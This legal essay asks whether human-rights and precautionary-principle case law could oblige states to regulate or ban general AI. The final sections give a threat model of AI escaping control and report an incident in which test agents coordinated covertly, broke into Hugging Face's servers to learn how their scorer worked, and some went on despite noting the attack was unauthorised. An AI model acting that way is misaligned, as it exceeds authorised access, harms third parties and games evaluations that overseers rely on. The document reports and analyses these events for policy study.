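The court said that Article 2 applies to a dangerous activity only if there is a "real and imminent" risk to life. A risk is real if the threat is "serious, genuine and sufficiently ascertainable", and imminent if it is close in place and time. The judges applied this test generously, although its wording sounds almost as strict as that of *Osman*. They found the risk imminent because the applicants had long lived in municipalities that the state itself had listed as polluted, and could not avoid the pollution. The applicants did not have to prove that the pollution had caused an illness.

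This was a clear change from *Brincat and Others v. Malta* (2014), in which the court refused to apply Article 2 to shipyard workers whom asbestos had made ill, because their conditions were not life-threatening. The ECHR Blog points out that in the Italian case, death may have been a fairly remote prospect for any individual applicant. Strasbourg Observers, another blog about the court, traces the change to cases under Article 8, the right to private and family life, in which the judges had already developed these standards on care and causation.

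Paragraph 391 of the judgment is the most useful one for AI. In it, the court adopted "a precautionary approach" and held that scientific uncertainty about the effects on a particular applicant could not cancel the state's duty. One of the most important parts of that duty was to investigate the risk and assess its severity. If a government argued that nobody knows how dangerous general AI is, that uncertainty would therefore be a reason for it to investigate.

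However, everyone in the Italian case agreed that dioxins and heavy metals can kill, and the doubt was about whom they would harm. With superintelligence, experts disagree about whether the danger exists at all. The dumping in Italy had also gone on for decades, so the judges did not have to predict anything. Someone living beside a burning waste dump therefore has a much stronger claim that the threat is "ascertainable" than someone worried about a future AI system.

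The remedy also gives little support to the idea that the duty requires a ban. The dumping was already illegal, and Italy lost because it had been slow to enforce the law, clean up the land and inform residents. The European Court of Human Rights' *Judgment concerning Italy* (2025), a short notice of the ruling, lists the measures indicated to Italy: a comprehensive strategy, an independent monitoring mechanism and a public information platform. For AI, similar measures would mean testing models, monitoring laboratories and publishing the results. A state could have to do all of this even if the danger were far too uncertain to justify closing the laboratories.

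### The precautionary principle

The "precautionary approach" in the Italian judgment comes from environmental law. Its best-known version is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a UN conference in 1992. InforMEA's *Giacomelli v. Italy*, an entry in a database of environmental cases, reproduces the text. Under the principle, where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", a "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason for postponing "cost-effective measures to prevent environmental degradation". States should apply this approach widely, "according to their capabilities".

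The principle is easiest to justify when waiting for proof would be fatal. During the 1991 climate negotiations, when scientists were less sure than they are now that people were warming the planet, Vanuatu's ambassador said that small island states could not wait for certainty because "the proof, we fear, will kill us."

Under Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is not a valid reason to delay action against threats of serious or irreversible damage, but the principle does not specify how much evidence of a threat a state needs before it must act. Lawyers have therefore read it in three ways. The weakest reading permits a state to act, a stronger one requires it to act, and the strongest requires the developer to prove that an activity is safe.

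The claim that governments may act against an uncertain danger has the most support. In *EC–Hormones* (1998), the United States and Canada challenged a European ban on beef from cattle treated with growth hormones. The World Trade Organization's Appellate Body accepted that governments may rely in good faith on "a divergent opinion coming from qualified and respected sources". A state that banned superintelligence on the advice of a minority of respected scientists could cite that passage.

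The European Communities lost *EC–Hormones* because their ban on hormone-treated beef was not based on a proper risk assessment, and the precautionary principle did not release them from that requirement. They also lost *EC–Biotech* (2006), where a World Trade Organization panel found that a general moratorium on approving genetically modified products had caused undue delay. Under the precautionary principle, a government can act on uncertain evidence, but it still has to collect and assess that evidence.

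Support for a duty to act comes mainly from the law of the sea. In 2011 a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea gave an advisory opinion on states that sponsor companies to mine the deep seabed. The chamber held that precaution is part of such a state's duty of due diligence, and that the duty applies where evidence is insufficient but there are "plausible indications of potential risks". It also saw a trend towards making the precautionary approach part of customary law. In its 2024 advisory opinion on climate change, the full tribunal held that states must apply the precautionary approach when acting to prevent greenhouse gases from polluting the sea.

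"Plausible indications" is a low threshold, and the warnings about general AI would probably meet it. But both opinions interpret a treaty on the oceans and the rules made under it. Neither opinion is binding, and neither dealt with a danger whose very existence experts doubted.

The tribunal's orders in actual disputes also vary. In 1999 it told Japan, Australia and New Zealand to refrain from experimental fishing for southern bluefin tuna, although scientists disagreed about the state of the stock. A separate arbitral panel lifted the order a year later because it had no jurisdiction. In 2001 Ireland asked the tribunal to stop Britain from opening a nuclear fuel plant at Sellafield. Citing "prudence and caution", the judges ordered the two governments only to cooperate and exchange information, and the plant went ahead.

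The European Court of Human Rights used the precautionary principle in *Tătar v. Romania* (2009). In January 2000, a dam at a gold-processing plant in Baia Mare gave way and released cyanide-contaminated water into the rivers. A father and son who lived nearby could not prove that the plant had worsened the son's asthma, but the court still held that Romania had violated Article 8 by failing to assess the risks properly and inform the public. The case is good authority for a duty to investigate, though cyanide and its effects were well known.

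European Union law goes further. In *Pillbox 38* (2016), a case about electronic cigarettes, the EU's Court of Justice said that the legislature had to act once it learned of "serious scientific information alleging the existence of potential risks to human health" from a relatively new product. An AI model is also a relatively new product, so this may be the closest precedent for a European duty to regulate, though it cannot bind the United States or China.

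In 2006, the panel in *EC–Biotech* observed that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a principle of general or customary law. Since then, advisory opinions on the law of the sea have strengthened the case for recognising it, and in 2025 the International Court of Justice treated precaution as part of the care that states must take to prevent significant environmental harm. A general duty to take precautions against every kind of technology remains unproven.

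Advocates of a ban would gain most from shifting the burden of proof to developers. Nobody can currently prove that a superintelligence would be safe, so developers who had to prove it first could not begin. The World Charter for Nature, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 1982, takes this approach, saying that where people do not fully understand an activity's potential adverse effects, the activity "should not proceed". In 1995 Judge Weeramantry of the International Court of Justice defended the same idea in a dissent about French nuclear tests, reasoning that the country running the tests held most of the information about their dangers. AI companies likewise know far more about their unreleased models than any regulator does.

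But the Charter is not binding, and Weeramantry was in the minority. In *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay* (2010), Argentina argued that Uruguay had to prove that a mill on their shared river would not damage the environment. The International Court of Justice said in paragraph 164 that precaution might be relevant to interpreting the treaty between them, but did not therefore reverse the burden of proof. The mill stayed open. International law therefore gives opponents of general AI little basis for insisting that developers prove it is safe before the state may allow it.

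### From precaution to a duty to regulate AI

Druzin and colleagues have made the fullest attempt to apply this law to human extinction. Their argument, published in the Michigan Journal of International Law in 2025, has six steps:

1. Many experts think that AI could end humanity. They do not agree on the probability, but it is generally thought to be above zero.
2. Precaution is a general principle of international law. It began with the environment, but states have since written it into treaties on chemicals, biotechnology and food safety.
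3. Extinction would be serious and irreversible, so scientific uncertainty does not excuse a state for doing nothing about it.
4. The right to life obliges states to protect people from private companies and from threats with no human author, such as diseases and mudslides. An AI that had escaped human control would therefore be covered.
5. Human rights bodies have read precaution into the right to life, so the duty can apply before a threat is certain or imminent.
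6. States must therefore regulate AI to reduce the risk of extinction.

General principles are a third source of international law, alongside treaties and custom. They are rules that states recognise in common, such as the duty to act in good faith. If precaution is a general principle, a state cannot escape it by declining to sign a treaty. Druzin and colleagues also regard the right to life as customary law, which would bind China even though it has not ratified the Covenant.

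They combine the two bodies of law because human rights courts and committees already hear complaints, while it might be hard to find an international tribunal with power to apply the precautionary principle to AI.

Step 5 relies partly on paragraph 62 of General Comment 36, which tells states to pay due regard to the precautionary approach when they protect the environment. It also relies on a 2017 opinion in which the Inter-American Court of Human Rights said that states must act with precaution to protect life from serious and irreversible environmental damage. Yuval Shany, the comment's lead author, said during the drafting that a state that ignored the causes of a violation would be acting only after the harm was done.

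Druzin and colleagues explicitly leave open what form regulation should take and invite others to work it out, so their article does not argue for a duty to ban. The closest they come to one is suggesting that AI products should stay off the market until developers fully understand the potential adverse effects. No developer can claim that today, so the rule would be extremely strict. But it would restrict sales, not development, and it depends on shifting the burden of proof, which they concede does not yet have enough international support.

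### Whether precaution extends to AI

Step 2 is the part of the argument most open to challenge. Arie Trouwborst, a specialist in environmental law, wrote in 2007 that precaution in general international law "is restricted to the environment". The Appellate Body in *EC–Hormones* was also doubtful, saying that the principle still awaited "authoritative formulation" outside environmental law. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge both statements, but side with textbook writers who see the principle spreading to other subjects.

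Treaties on chemicals and food safety show that states accept precaution outside conservation, but also that they usually adopt it one subject at a time, by writing it into an agreement. States have made no such agreement about extinction from AI. The human rights materials in step 5 have the same limitation, since paragraph 62 and the Inter-American opinion are both about the environment.

The argument would be stronger without step 2. The right to life already requires due diligence, and how much care is reasonable depends on how bad the harm could be as well as how likely it is. A careful person takes more trouble over a small chance of killing a crowd than over a small chance of breaking a window. So a court could require a state to investigate and supervise general AI without first deciding whether precaution is a principle of general law. The judges in the Italian waste case reasoned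 in much this way, mentioning precaution but basing the duty on Article 2.

### The island cases

Druzin and colleagues also cite two climate cases as evidence that a threat to life need not be imminent. The UN Human Rights Committee decided both cases and found no violation of the right to life in either.

Ioane Teitiota, from the low-lying Pacific country of Kiribati, sought protection in New Zealand because the rising sea was spoiling the fresh water and causing violent disputes over land. New Zealand deported him in 2015. In *Teitiota v. New Zealand*, the Committee accepted that climate change could make a country so dangerous that sending people back would violate Article 6, and that Kiribati might become uninhabitable in 10 to 15 years. But it upheld New Zealand's decision because it thought this left time for Kiribati, with help from other countries, to protect its people or move them.

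*Daniel Billy v. Australia* (2022) is closer to the AI argument, because the complaint was against the claimants' own government. Eight people from islands in the Torres Strait, between Australia and New Guinea, said that Australia had done too little about the rising sea. The Committee found that Australia had violated their rights to home and family life and to their culture, but not their right to life. It again noted that 10 to 15 years would allow the state to act, and Australia was already taking measures such as building sea walls. Several members dissented on the right to life.

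Druzin and colleagues are right that the Committee was willing to consider a threat more than a decade away. But the distance of the threat counted against the claimants, so the cases support their argument much less than a bare citation suggests. A government could use *Billy* to argue that superintelligence is still some years off and that its testing programme is a protective measure, as a sea wall is against flooding.

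A reasonable reply is that the danger from AI could grow much faster than the sea rises. A government can watch the sea rise and strengthen its defences, but some researchers fear that an AI could improve itself from roughly human ability to far beyond it within months or even minutes. A state that waited for clearer signs might then have no time left to act. If that forecast is plausible, the 10 to 15 years that excused Australia would be a reason to start early. *Billy* also offers little defence to a government that has taken no measures at all.

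### Sunstein's objection

In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that a strong version of the precautionary principle would forbid "regulation, inaction, and every step in between", because every choice carries some risk of serious harm. A regulator that keeps a new drug off the market protects patients from side effects but may let others die of the disease. Sunstein argues that people think the principle gives clear advice only because they notice some risks and overlook the rest.

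The objection applies to general AI. Building it might kill people, but so might banning it, if it would have found new medicines. John McGinnis, another legal scholar, adds that the benefits of AI are certain while the existential danger is speculative, so regulation aimed at that danger should wait until regulators know more.

Sunstein makes an exception for possible catastrophes to which people cannot assign a probability. For these he accepts what he calls an Anti-Catastrophe Principle, which draws on maximin, the decision-theory rule of choosing the option with the least bad worst outcome. Under maximin, a driver who has no idea whether a bridge will hold should take the long way round, because the worst result of the detour is arriving late. When the probability of catastrophe is unknown, Sunstein thinks that "a large margin of safety makes a great deal of sense". Druzin and colleagues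 rely on this passage to answer critics of AI regulation who cite him.

The exception fits superintelligence reasonably well, since extinction is as bad as an outcome can be and nobody has a reliable way to calculate its probability. But Sunstein wants regulators to choose the least costly means that achieve their aim, which would favour licensing over a ban if licensing worked. Maximin also doesn't clearly favour either option if both could end in catastrophe. Someone who believes that a ban would hand superintelligence to a reckless government, or leave the world defenceless against an engineered plague, would have to compare how likely the disasters on each side are. Sunstein was also recommending a policy, so a judge who found his reasoning persuasive would still need a treaty or a constitution before ordering a government to follow it.

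## Courts asked to stop a technology that might cause catastrophe

People have gone to court to stop nuclear reactors, a particle accelerator and genetically modified crops because they feared a disaster. Most lost, usually because judges left it to the government to assess the danger. A few won, and the differences between the cases help predict how a court would treat a claim about general AI.

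### Nuclear reactors

The leading German case concerned a fast breeder, a type of reactor that makes more nuclear fuel than it burns. In December 1972 the authorities issued the first construction permit for one at Kalkar, near the Dutch border. The owner of a farm within a mile of the site sued to have the permit revoked, partly because he thought it infringed his right to life. A higher administrative court thought plutonium raised such serious issues that parliament should have written more specific rules for breeders, and it referred the matter to the constitutional court.

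In *Kalkar Case 1* (1978), Germany's Federal Constitutional Court upheld the Atomic Energy Act. The Act allowed a licence only if the operator took every precaution necessary in light of existing scientific knowledge and technology. An operator who met that standard could build, even though nobody could rule out an accident with absolute certainty. The court called the remaining danger a residual risk. It reasoned that doubts beyond the limits of practical reason come from the limits of human knowledge, so they are inescapable and all citizens have to bear them.

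The judges also read the Act as requiring that accidents be as unlikely as possible, with a stricter standard for those with worse consequences. They held that parliament itself had to decide whether to permit nuclear energy, and might have to reconsider if new developments called that decision into question. But they refused to replace parliament's assessment with their own, because they had no legal criteria for judging an uncertain future.

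Both sides of the argument about AI can cite Kalkar. A government could describe the danger from superintelligence as a residual risk that everyone must bear. An advocate of a ban could reply that the risk at Kalkar was "residual" only because engineers already knew how to prevent most accidents. If a parliament applied the same licensing standard to superintelligence, a regulator probably could not license it today, because experts have not agreed on which precautions would be enough. The standard would in practice be a ban until knowledge improved. However, the court was upholding a standard that parliament had chosen, and did not say that the constitution requires the same standard for every technology.

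The judges had allowed the reactor, but politicians eventually stopped it. The builders finished it in the 1980s, but it never went into operation, and the federal government abandoned it in 1991.

In *Balmer-Schafroth v. Switzerland*, the Mühleberg case, ten residents argued that a nuclear plant had construction defects and fell short of current safety standards. No Swiss court could review the extension of the plant's licence, so they relied on Article 6 of the European Convention, which guarantees a court hearing in disputes over a person's civil rights. In 1997 the European Court of Human Rights held by 12 votes to 8 that Article 6 did not apply because the link between the licence and the residents' right to physical safety was too remote. The Court therefore did not assess the danger itself. Some of the dissenting judges asked whether people had to be irradiated before they could go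 to court.

Three years later the same court rejected a similar claim about Beznau, another Swiss plant, and said that each state should decide through its own democratic process how to regulate nuclear power. The court did not decide in either case whether the right to life requires a state to close an unsafe reactor.

India's Supreme Court did consider the danger when G. Sundarrajan, an environmental campaigner, tried to stop two Russian-designed reactors at Kudankulam in Tamil Nadu, on a coast that the 2004 tsunami had struck. He argued that the plant should not start until the operator had carried out 17 further safety measures, which Indian experts had recommended after the 2011 Fukushima accident. He relied on the right to life in Article 21 of the constitution.

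The court refused to stop the plant in May 2013. It said that parliament had chosen nuclear energy, that the expert bodies considered the plant safe, and that public fear, even if legitimate, could not outweigh the project's benefits to the country. But it also issued 15 directions, including that the operator obtain final clearance from the regulators before starting the plant and that the authorities report to the court on safety. The judgment in Sundarrajan's case therefore supports a duty to regulate much better than a duty to ban.

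### The Large Hadron Collider

Lawsuits over the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) are a closer precedent for superintelligence than nuclear cases are. Everyone agrees that radiation kills, but people disagreed about whether the LHC posed any danger at all, and the feared result was the end of humanity. The LHC, run by the intergovernmental research organisation CERN, is a 27-kilometre ring under the French–Swiss border that smashes subatomic particles together at very high energies.

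Some theories predicted that the collisions might create microscopic black holes. Physicists expected any such black hole to evaporate at once, but a few critics feared that one might survive, grow and swallow the Earth.

Several critics, including the German biochemist Otto Rössler, asked the European Court of Human Rights to block the launch of the Large Hadron Collider, planned for 10 September 2008. Swissinfo's *Court rejects protest against Big Bang machine* reported that the court refused but had yet to rule on their right-to-life complaint.

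In Hawaii, Luis Sancho and Walter Wagner sued the US Department of Energy, CERN and others. They feared that the collider would create a black hole, a clump of exotic matter called a "strangelet" that would convert the whole planet into more of itself, or a hypothetical particle called a magnetic monopole that would start a runaway reaction. They mainly argued that the US government had broken the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires an environmental impact statement before any "major Federal action" that significantly affects the environment.

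In *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al* (2008), the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii dismissed a suit over the Large Hadron Collider without deciding whether the collider was safe. The judge found that U.S. involvement was not a major federal action, because the United States had paid 531 million dollars towards construction, less than a tenth of the cost, and was only a non-voting observer on CERN's council. The plaintiffs had also cited the European version of the precautionary principle, which the judge said was not part of American law. She added that the debate belonged in the political process.

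Wagner appealed and lost for different reasons in the Ninth Circuit's *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al* (2010), a short ruling that does not count as precedent. The judges said he lacked standing, the legal interest a claimant must show before a court will hear the case. Standing requires a "credible threat of harm", and he had shown only that the experiments had "potential adverse consequences". An order against the US government would not have helped him anyway, because the government did not control the collider.

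The first of these problems would remain for AI, because the Ninth Circuit does not count speculative fear of future harm as an injury. The second would be smaller, because the US government could stop American developers if it wanted to. Even if Sancho and Wagner had won completely, the government would only have had to write an impact statement.

The German case is the most informative about a duty to protect life. The claimant, a German citizen living in Zurich, about 220 kilometres from CERN, thought that in the worst case the planet had less than five years left. She asked the courts to make Germany, a member of CERN, press CERN to limit the collider's energy to that of older machines, at least until experiments had disproved the warning. The lower courts refused because they thought the danger too improbable.

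The Federal Constitutional Court (2010) refused to hear her complaint. The judges confirmed that the state has a duty to protect life, but said the state need not disprove every warning. A claimant must first show that a danger exists by giving a coherent account of how the harm would occur. The woman relied partly on ideas, such as an "atto-quasar", that nobody had published or worked out. She also argued that the warning stood because nobody had refuted it, but the court thought people could use that argument to block any research project.

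According to the 2010 news report *German fails to prove atom-smasher will end world*, the court also noted the "overwhelming scientific opinion" that the experiments were safe. A later German ruling reached the same result. Live Science's *Atom Smasher Won't Create Planet-Eating Black Hole, Court Says* reports that this ruling relied on CERN's 2003 and 2008 safety reports.

The claimant lost, but the 2010 order contains some of the most useful wording for an advocate of strict AI rules. The judges said that the worse the possible harm, the less probable it has to be before the state must act. A scientific project's apocalyptic consequences must be "practically excluded" given current science and technology. If there is a comprehensible possibility of such harm that scientists either discuss or cannot completely exclude, the state must take suitable precautions and refrain from taking part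 in the dangerous activity itself.

A claimant could probably meet this test more easily for superintelligence than for black holes, because AI researchers publish and debate accounts of how people might lose control of such a system. For private laboratories, however, the court asked only for "suitable precautions", which could mean licensing and inspection. The wording comes closest to a duty to ban if the German state itself helped build superintelligence, because the state would then have to stop. The passage has limited authority because it came from a three-judge chamber, not a full panel of eight, and the judges did not need it to reject the complaint.

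A German court might also not accept that the danger is real. The judges said courts may check whether the government has considered all tenable scientific findings but may not settle a scientific dispute themselves. In the collider case, the government had looked at the evidence and concluded there was no danger. If it did the same for AI, the claimant would have to challenge how it reached that conclusion.

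German judges defer to cautious governments as well. In *Application for judicial review in the matter of the Genetic Engineering Act* (2010), the Federal Constitutional Court rejected a challenge by the state of Saxony-Anhalt to federal rules on genetically modified organisms, including a public register of where people grow them. The German parliament would therefore have a good chance of defending a law that restricted AI, though a citizen would struggle to force it to pass one.

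### Science that judges cannot follow

The American lawsuit ended without a ruling on whether the collider was dangerous. In *The Black Hole Case*, the American law professor Johnson (2009) asked what a judge should do if such a case got that far. He thought another doomsday case might soon reach the courts, and listed "artificially intelligent machines" among the possible causes.

American courts can stop an activity because it is risky, although they rarely do. Johnson's best precedent is *Harris Stanley Coal* (1946), in which a railway in the Kentucky mountains tried to stop a mining company from removing the pillars of coal that held up the ground. The trial judge thought that a landslide was unlikely to hit a passing train and refused an injunction, an order to stop. The appeal court agreed that a disaster was unlikely but reversed the decision, saying that a court "will not gamble with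 human life, at whatever odds".

A claimant who wants an immediate halt can ask for a preliminary injunction, which lasts until the trial ends. Under one version of the test, the claimant must raise "serious questions" and show that refusing the order would do much more harm than granting it. The second part is easy to show if the feared harm is the end of the world. For the first, a judge would have to decide, perhaps within ten days, whether the physics deserved to be taken seriously. One CERN physicist doubted that even well-educated physicists from other fields could follow the main safety paper on black holes.

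Johnson argues that judges' usual ways of choosing between expert witnesses fail here. Nearly all the experts on particle physics depend on the field for their careers, and the ones who expect a catastrophe fear for their lives, so every witness has a personal stake. American courts ask whether an expert's theory is testable, but confirming the critics' theory would mean destroying the planet. Courts also ask whether other scientists accept an expert's theory, which is little help if the whole profession wants the experiment to go ahead.

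Johnson therefore suggests that judges examine the people and methods behind a safety claim. He would have them look for four weaknesses:

- The underlying theory might be defective.
- The scientists might have made mistakes in their work.
- They might have been too ready to believe that the project was safe, or neglected signs that it was not.
- Money, careers or loyalties might have influenced them.

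A judge can investigate most of this without understanding the equations. She could ask who paid for a safety report, whether anyone outside the organisation had checked it, and what happened to employees who disagreed.

The method would suit AI fairly well. Companies write many of the safety reports on their own models, and the staff who write them may own shares in the company. But some leaders of AI companies warn that their own technology could be catastrophic. These warnings are more credible because they seem to go against the speaker's financial interest, though a cynic might say they also advertise the product's power. Testing is also easier, since researchers can look for dangerous behaviour in today's weaker models. However, researchers may learn little from those tests about a superintelligence, and a full test could be as dangerous as the one the collider's critics feared.

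A judge who finds bias in a laboratory has a reason to distrust its safety report, but she still doesn't know how likely a disaster is. Most research organisations want their projects to continue, so a court that granted injunctions for bias alone would stop a lot of harmless work.

### The chance that the safety argument is wrong

Three researchers at the University of Oxford worked out what an unreliable safety argument does to the probability of disaster. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that when experts calculate a risk, they give the probability of harm on the assumption that their argument is sound. The true risk also has to include the chance that it isn't:

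P(harm) = P(harm | argument sound) × P(argument sound) + P(harm | argument unsound) × P(argument unsound)

The vertical bar means "given that". Suppose a safety report puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion, but its argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed. Suppose also that the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand if the argument is flawed. These numbers are invented for illustration.

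- If the argument is sound: 0.000000001 × 0.999 = about 0.000000001
- If the argument is unsound: 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001

The total probability of catastrophe is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the figure in the report. Roughly 99.9% of it comes from the chance that the argument is flawed, so making the original calculation more precise would hardly help. An independent argument for safety would help much more, because both arguments would then have to be flawed for the case for safety to fail.

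Ord and colleagues argue that a flaw would more likely mean the experts had underestimated the danger than overestimated it, because an estimate of one in a billion is so low that almost any other figure would be higher.

They also offer evidence that one in a thousand is a reasonable estimate of the chance of error. One statistical model suggested that journals would retract between one in a thousand and one in a hundred papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. Even careful physicists make serious mistakes. In 1954 American weapons designers predicted that the Castle Bravo nuclear test would yield four to eight megatons, but it yielded fifteen because they had overlooked a reaction involving one form of lithium.

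A safety argument for an earlier particle accelerator, at Brookhaven in New York, was also flawed. It relied partly on the fact that natural collisions in space had not destroyed the Earth. But people can only observe a planet that has survived, so they would find the Earth intact even if such disasters were common. Two researchers noticed and corrected the mistake only after the accelerator had been running for five years. Their estimate of the risk was still extremely low.

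Ord and colleagues calculated how safe the LHC would have to be if society accepted at most 1,000 expected deaths. With 6.5 billion people then alive, the chance of it destroying the Earth would have to be below about one in 6.5 million. Even if the safety argument had only a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%, and they saw no good reason to be that confident. They did not claim that a disaster was likely. They praised the safety work for combining three separate arguments, and asked for further study before anyone relied on it. The LHC has since run for years without harm, but that would also be the expected result if the risk had been one in a million.

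*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies the same reasoning to the courts. Michelangelo Mangano, a co-author of the main safety paper, had spoken of probabilities below 10^-40. Nobody can be that sure an estimate is right, so a judge should pay more attention to how it might have gone wrong.

The German constitutional court took nearly the opposite view. In 2010 it said that general mistrust of the laws of physics was not enough to support a claim, and that citizens must bear uncertainties beyond current human knowledge. Most of the one-in-a-million probability in the example would count as this kind of uncertainty, so a German court would probably ignore it. The court feared that claimants could otherwise block any research. Ord and colleagues discuss a similar worry, that nobody could safely drop a pencil because doing so might somehow destroy the world.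 They answer that no plausible mechanism connects the two, so not dropping the pencil seems just as dangerous. The court's requirement that claimants give a coherent account of the harm excludes similar claims.

The formula matters less for general AI than for the collider, because it makes a large difference only when the official estimate is tiny. If experts already put a risk at 10%, an extra thousandth of a percentage point is unimportant. But the formula is a good answer to a government that calls the danger negligible. Suppose an official report put the risk from superintelligence at one in a million. Nobody has a tested theory of how such a system would behave, so one might guess that the report had a one in ten chance of being wrong, and that if it was wrong the risk would be one in a hundred. The overall risk would then be about one in a thousand. These figures are also invented,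 and a sceptic could choose lower ones, but the government would have to explain why its report deserved so much confidence.

### Genetically modified crops in the Philippines

Courts in the Philippines have been much more willing to act under uncertainty. The country's constitution protects the people's right to "a balanced and healthful ecology", and courts can issue a special order, the writ of kalikasan ("nature"), against environmental damage that threatens people in at least two cities or provinces. Under the rules for environmental cases, judges are to apply the precautionary principle when scientists are unsure whether an activity causes harm, and to give the constitutional right the benefit of the doubt.

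In 2012 Greenpeace and MASIPAG, a network of farmers and scientists, used the writ to challenge field trials of an aubergine with a bacterial gene that made it poisonous to an insect pest. They feared that the gene would spread to other plants and that the fruit might be unsafe to eat. The Court of Appeals heard the rival experts together so they could answer one another, and in 2013 it ordered the trials to stop. The Supreme Court upheld the order in December 2015. It found that scientists disagreed about the crop's safety, that the possible damage was serious and irreversible, and that the authorities had not properly assessed the environmental effects or consulted the public. It also struck down the national rules for approving such crops and suspended new approvals until the government issued new rules.

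In July 2016, less than eight months after this victory, the Supreme Court set its decision aside without deciding that the aubergine was safe. The trials had finished and the permits had expired before the court first ruled, so there was nothing left to stop.

MASIPAG and other groups later challenged the commercial growing of the aubergine and Golden Rice, which contains a substance the body turns into vitamin A. In April 2024 the Court of Appeals cited conflicting scientific views and revoked the permits for both crops until the developers proved that the crops were safe and complied with the law. The decision could be appealed to the Supreme Court, which had already set aside one such ban.

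In these cases the courts put the burden of proof on developers, which international law has not done. The cases also show that, as Sunstein warned, a judge who guards against one possible danger may leave people exposed to another. A lack of vitamin A blinds and kills children in poor countries, and food regulators in several countries had found Golden Rice, which was developed to supply the vitamin, safe to eat.

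### Why some claimants won

In practice, claimants did not do better by alleging a larger catastrophe. The railway won its case about a landslide and the Philippine groups won theirs about crops, while the people who feared the end of the world all lost. German law requires a lower probability when the harm would be worse, but the claimant still has to persuade a court that the danger is real. Someone suing over AI would therefore do better to start with a specific danger that researchers can already demonstrate, such as a model that helps with cyberattacks, than with human extinction. However, a court that accepted such a claim would have reason to order protection only against that danger.

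Courts refused to stop the reactors at Kalkar and Kudankulam, although nobody involved doubted that an accident could kill people. The rulings depended mostly on whether the authorities had examined the risk. American judges likewise let a laboratory for dangerous germs in California go ahead because the government had taken the required "hard look" at a possible terrorist attack, according to ELR's case summary, *Tri-Valley CAREs v. U.S. Department of Energy* (2012). In the Philippines, by contrast, the judges found that officials had not done their job. A court would therefore be fairly unlikely to issue an order against a government that tests advanced AI models and publishes its reasons for allowing them, but much more likely to do so against one that had never assessed superintelligence.

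The wording of the law also made a large difference. Philippine judges acted on uncertainty alone because their rules required it, whereas the judge in Hawaii could apply only a statute about paperwork. Courts do not have to wait for scientists to agree if the legislature has told them to err on the side of caution, but most legislatures have not done so for AI.

The claimants who won had asked for something fairly narrow. The Kentucky company had to stop one method of mining near a railway, and the 2024 ruling in the Philippines suspended two crops until their developers proved them safe. Neither court ordered anything close to a permanent ban on a whole field of technology, but a request to suspend one company's training run until the government had assessed it would follow these precedents quite closely.

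## Whether general AI is a danger of that kind

To satisfy premise 2, a claimant would have to explain how general AI could kill people, offer evidence that it might, and show that the government knew or ought to have known of the danger. Knowledge is fairly easy to prove. The evidence of danger is mixed. AI systems have already escaped their developers' controls, but nobody has shown that one could threaten a whole population.

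### How people could lose control

Developers train a model by automatically adjusting it until its outputs score well on tests, rather than by writing its behaviour line by line, and the model can learn to score well in ways they did not intend. Testers may miss this if the model behaves differently when it detects a test. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more money, computing power and access, and harder to achieve if the system pursuing it is shut down. A system much better than people at hacking, persuasion and planning might therefore acquire those resources, copy itself to computers outside its developers' reach and defeat attempts to stop it. It could then kill people by attacking them or by taking what they need to live.

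Researchers have seen the early steps of this account in existing models. The later steps need abilities that no known system has.

The International AI Safety Report 2026 is the closest thing to a joint expert opinion that a court could consult. More than 100 experts wrote it under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, with advisers nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. It makes no specific policy recommendations, as the legal blog Inside Privacy notes. The report says current systems lack the capabilities to cause a serious loss of control but are improving in relevant ways, such as working for longer without supervision. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, the scientists consider autonomous systems particularly risky because people find it hard to step in and limit the damage.

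Both sides could cite this report, since it treats the danger as a serious scientific question but does not find that the danger already exists. It was published in February 2026, five months before the most serious incident so far.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI tested how well several of its models could hack. In the test, called ExploitGym, each model had to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden code as proof. OpenAI ran many copies of the models as agents, meaning AI programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, and intended to isolate the copies from one another.

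Some of the tasks were impossible, and stuck agents began looking for ways to cheat. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents communicated through an unauthorised message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 of them joined an attack that no human directed. The target was Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran code on dozens of the company's servers and obtained passwords and some private data.

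The agents seem to have been trying to get a passing score. Many had already worked out the hidden code, but their messages show that they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained it. Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the test did not check how agents obtained the code, so the attack could not have raised their scores.

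The incident shows that AI systems can act well outside their authorised scope and get around technical barriers. Some agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorised, yet continued. Others declined to take part on the grounds that it was unethical.

The incident does not show a threat to a population. The agents stole data but injured nobody, and OpenAI began stopping the test runs once it had traced the activity. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI also said that the models had no malicious intent and were only trying to solve the test. This matters less in law than it might seem, because the methane hazard at the Istanbul tip did not involve malicious intent either. The scale of the harm is a better defence, since breaking into a company's servers is far less serious than disabling a state.

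OpenAI's slow response also matters to what a careful government should do, because a government that relies on developers to notice such problems may hear about them late. An OpenAI team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists several signs that the company missed. The alert that led OpenAI to the culprits came on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the break-in.

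OpenAI had not applied its usual protections to these tests. It later found that the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT could make the models over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure. It also said that its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have raised the alarm more than a day before the breach. These findings suggest that known safeguards work on today's models, although they come from the company that ran the tests.

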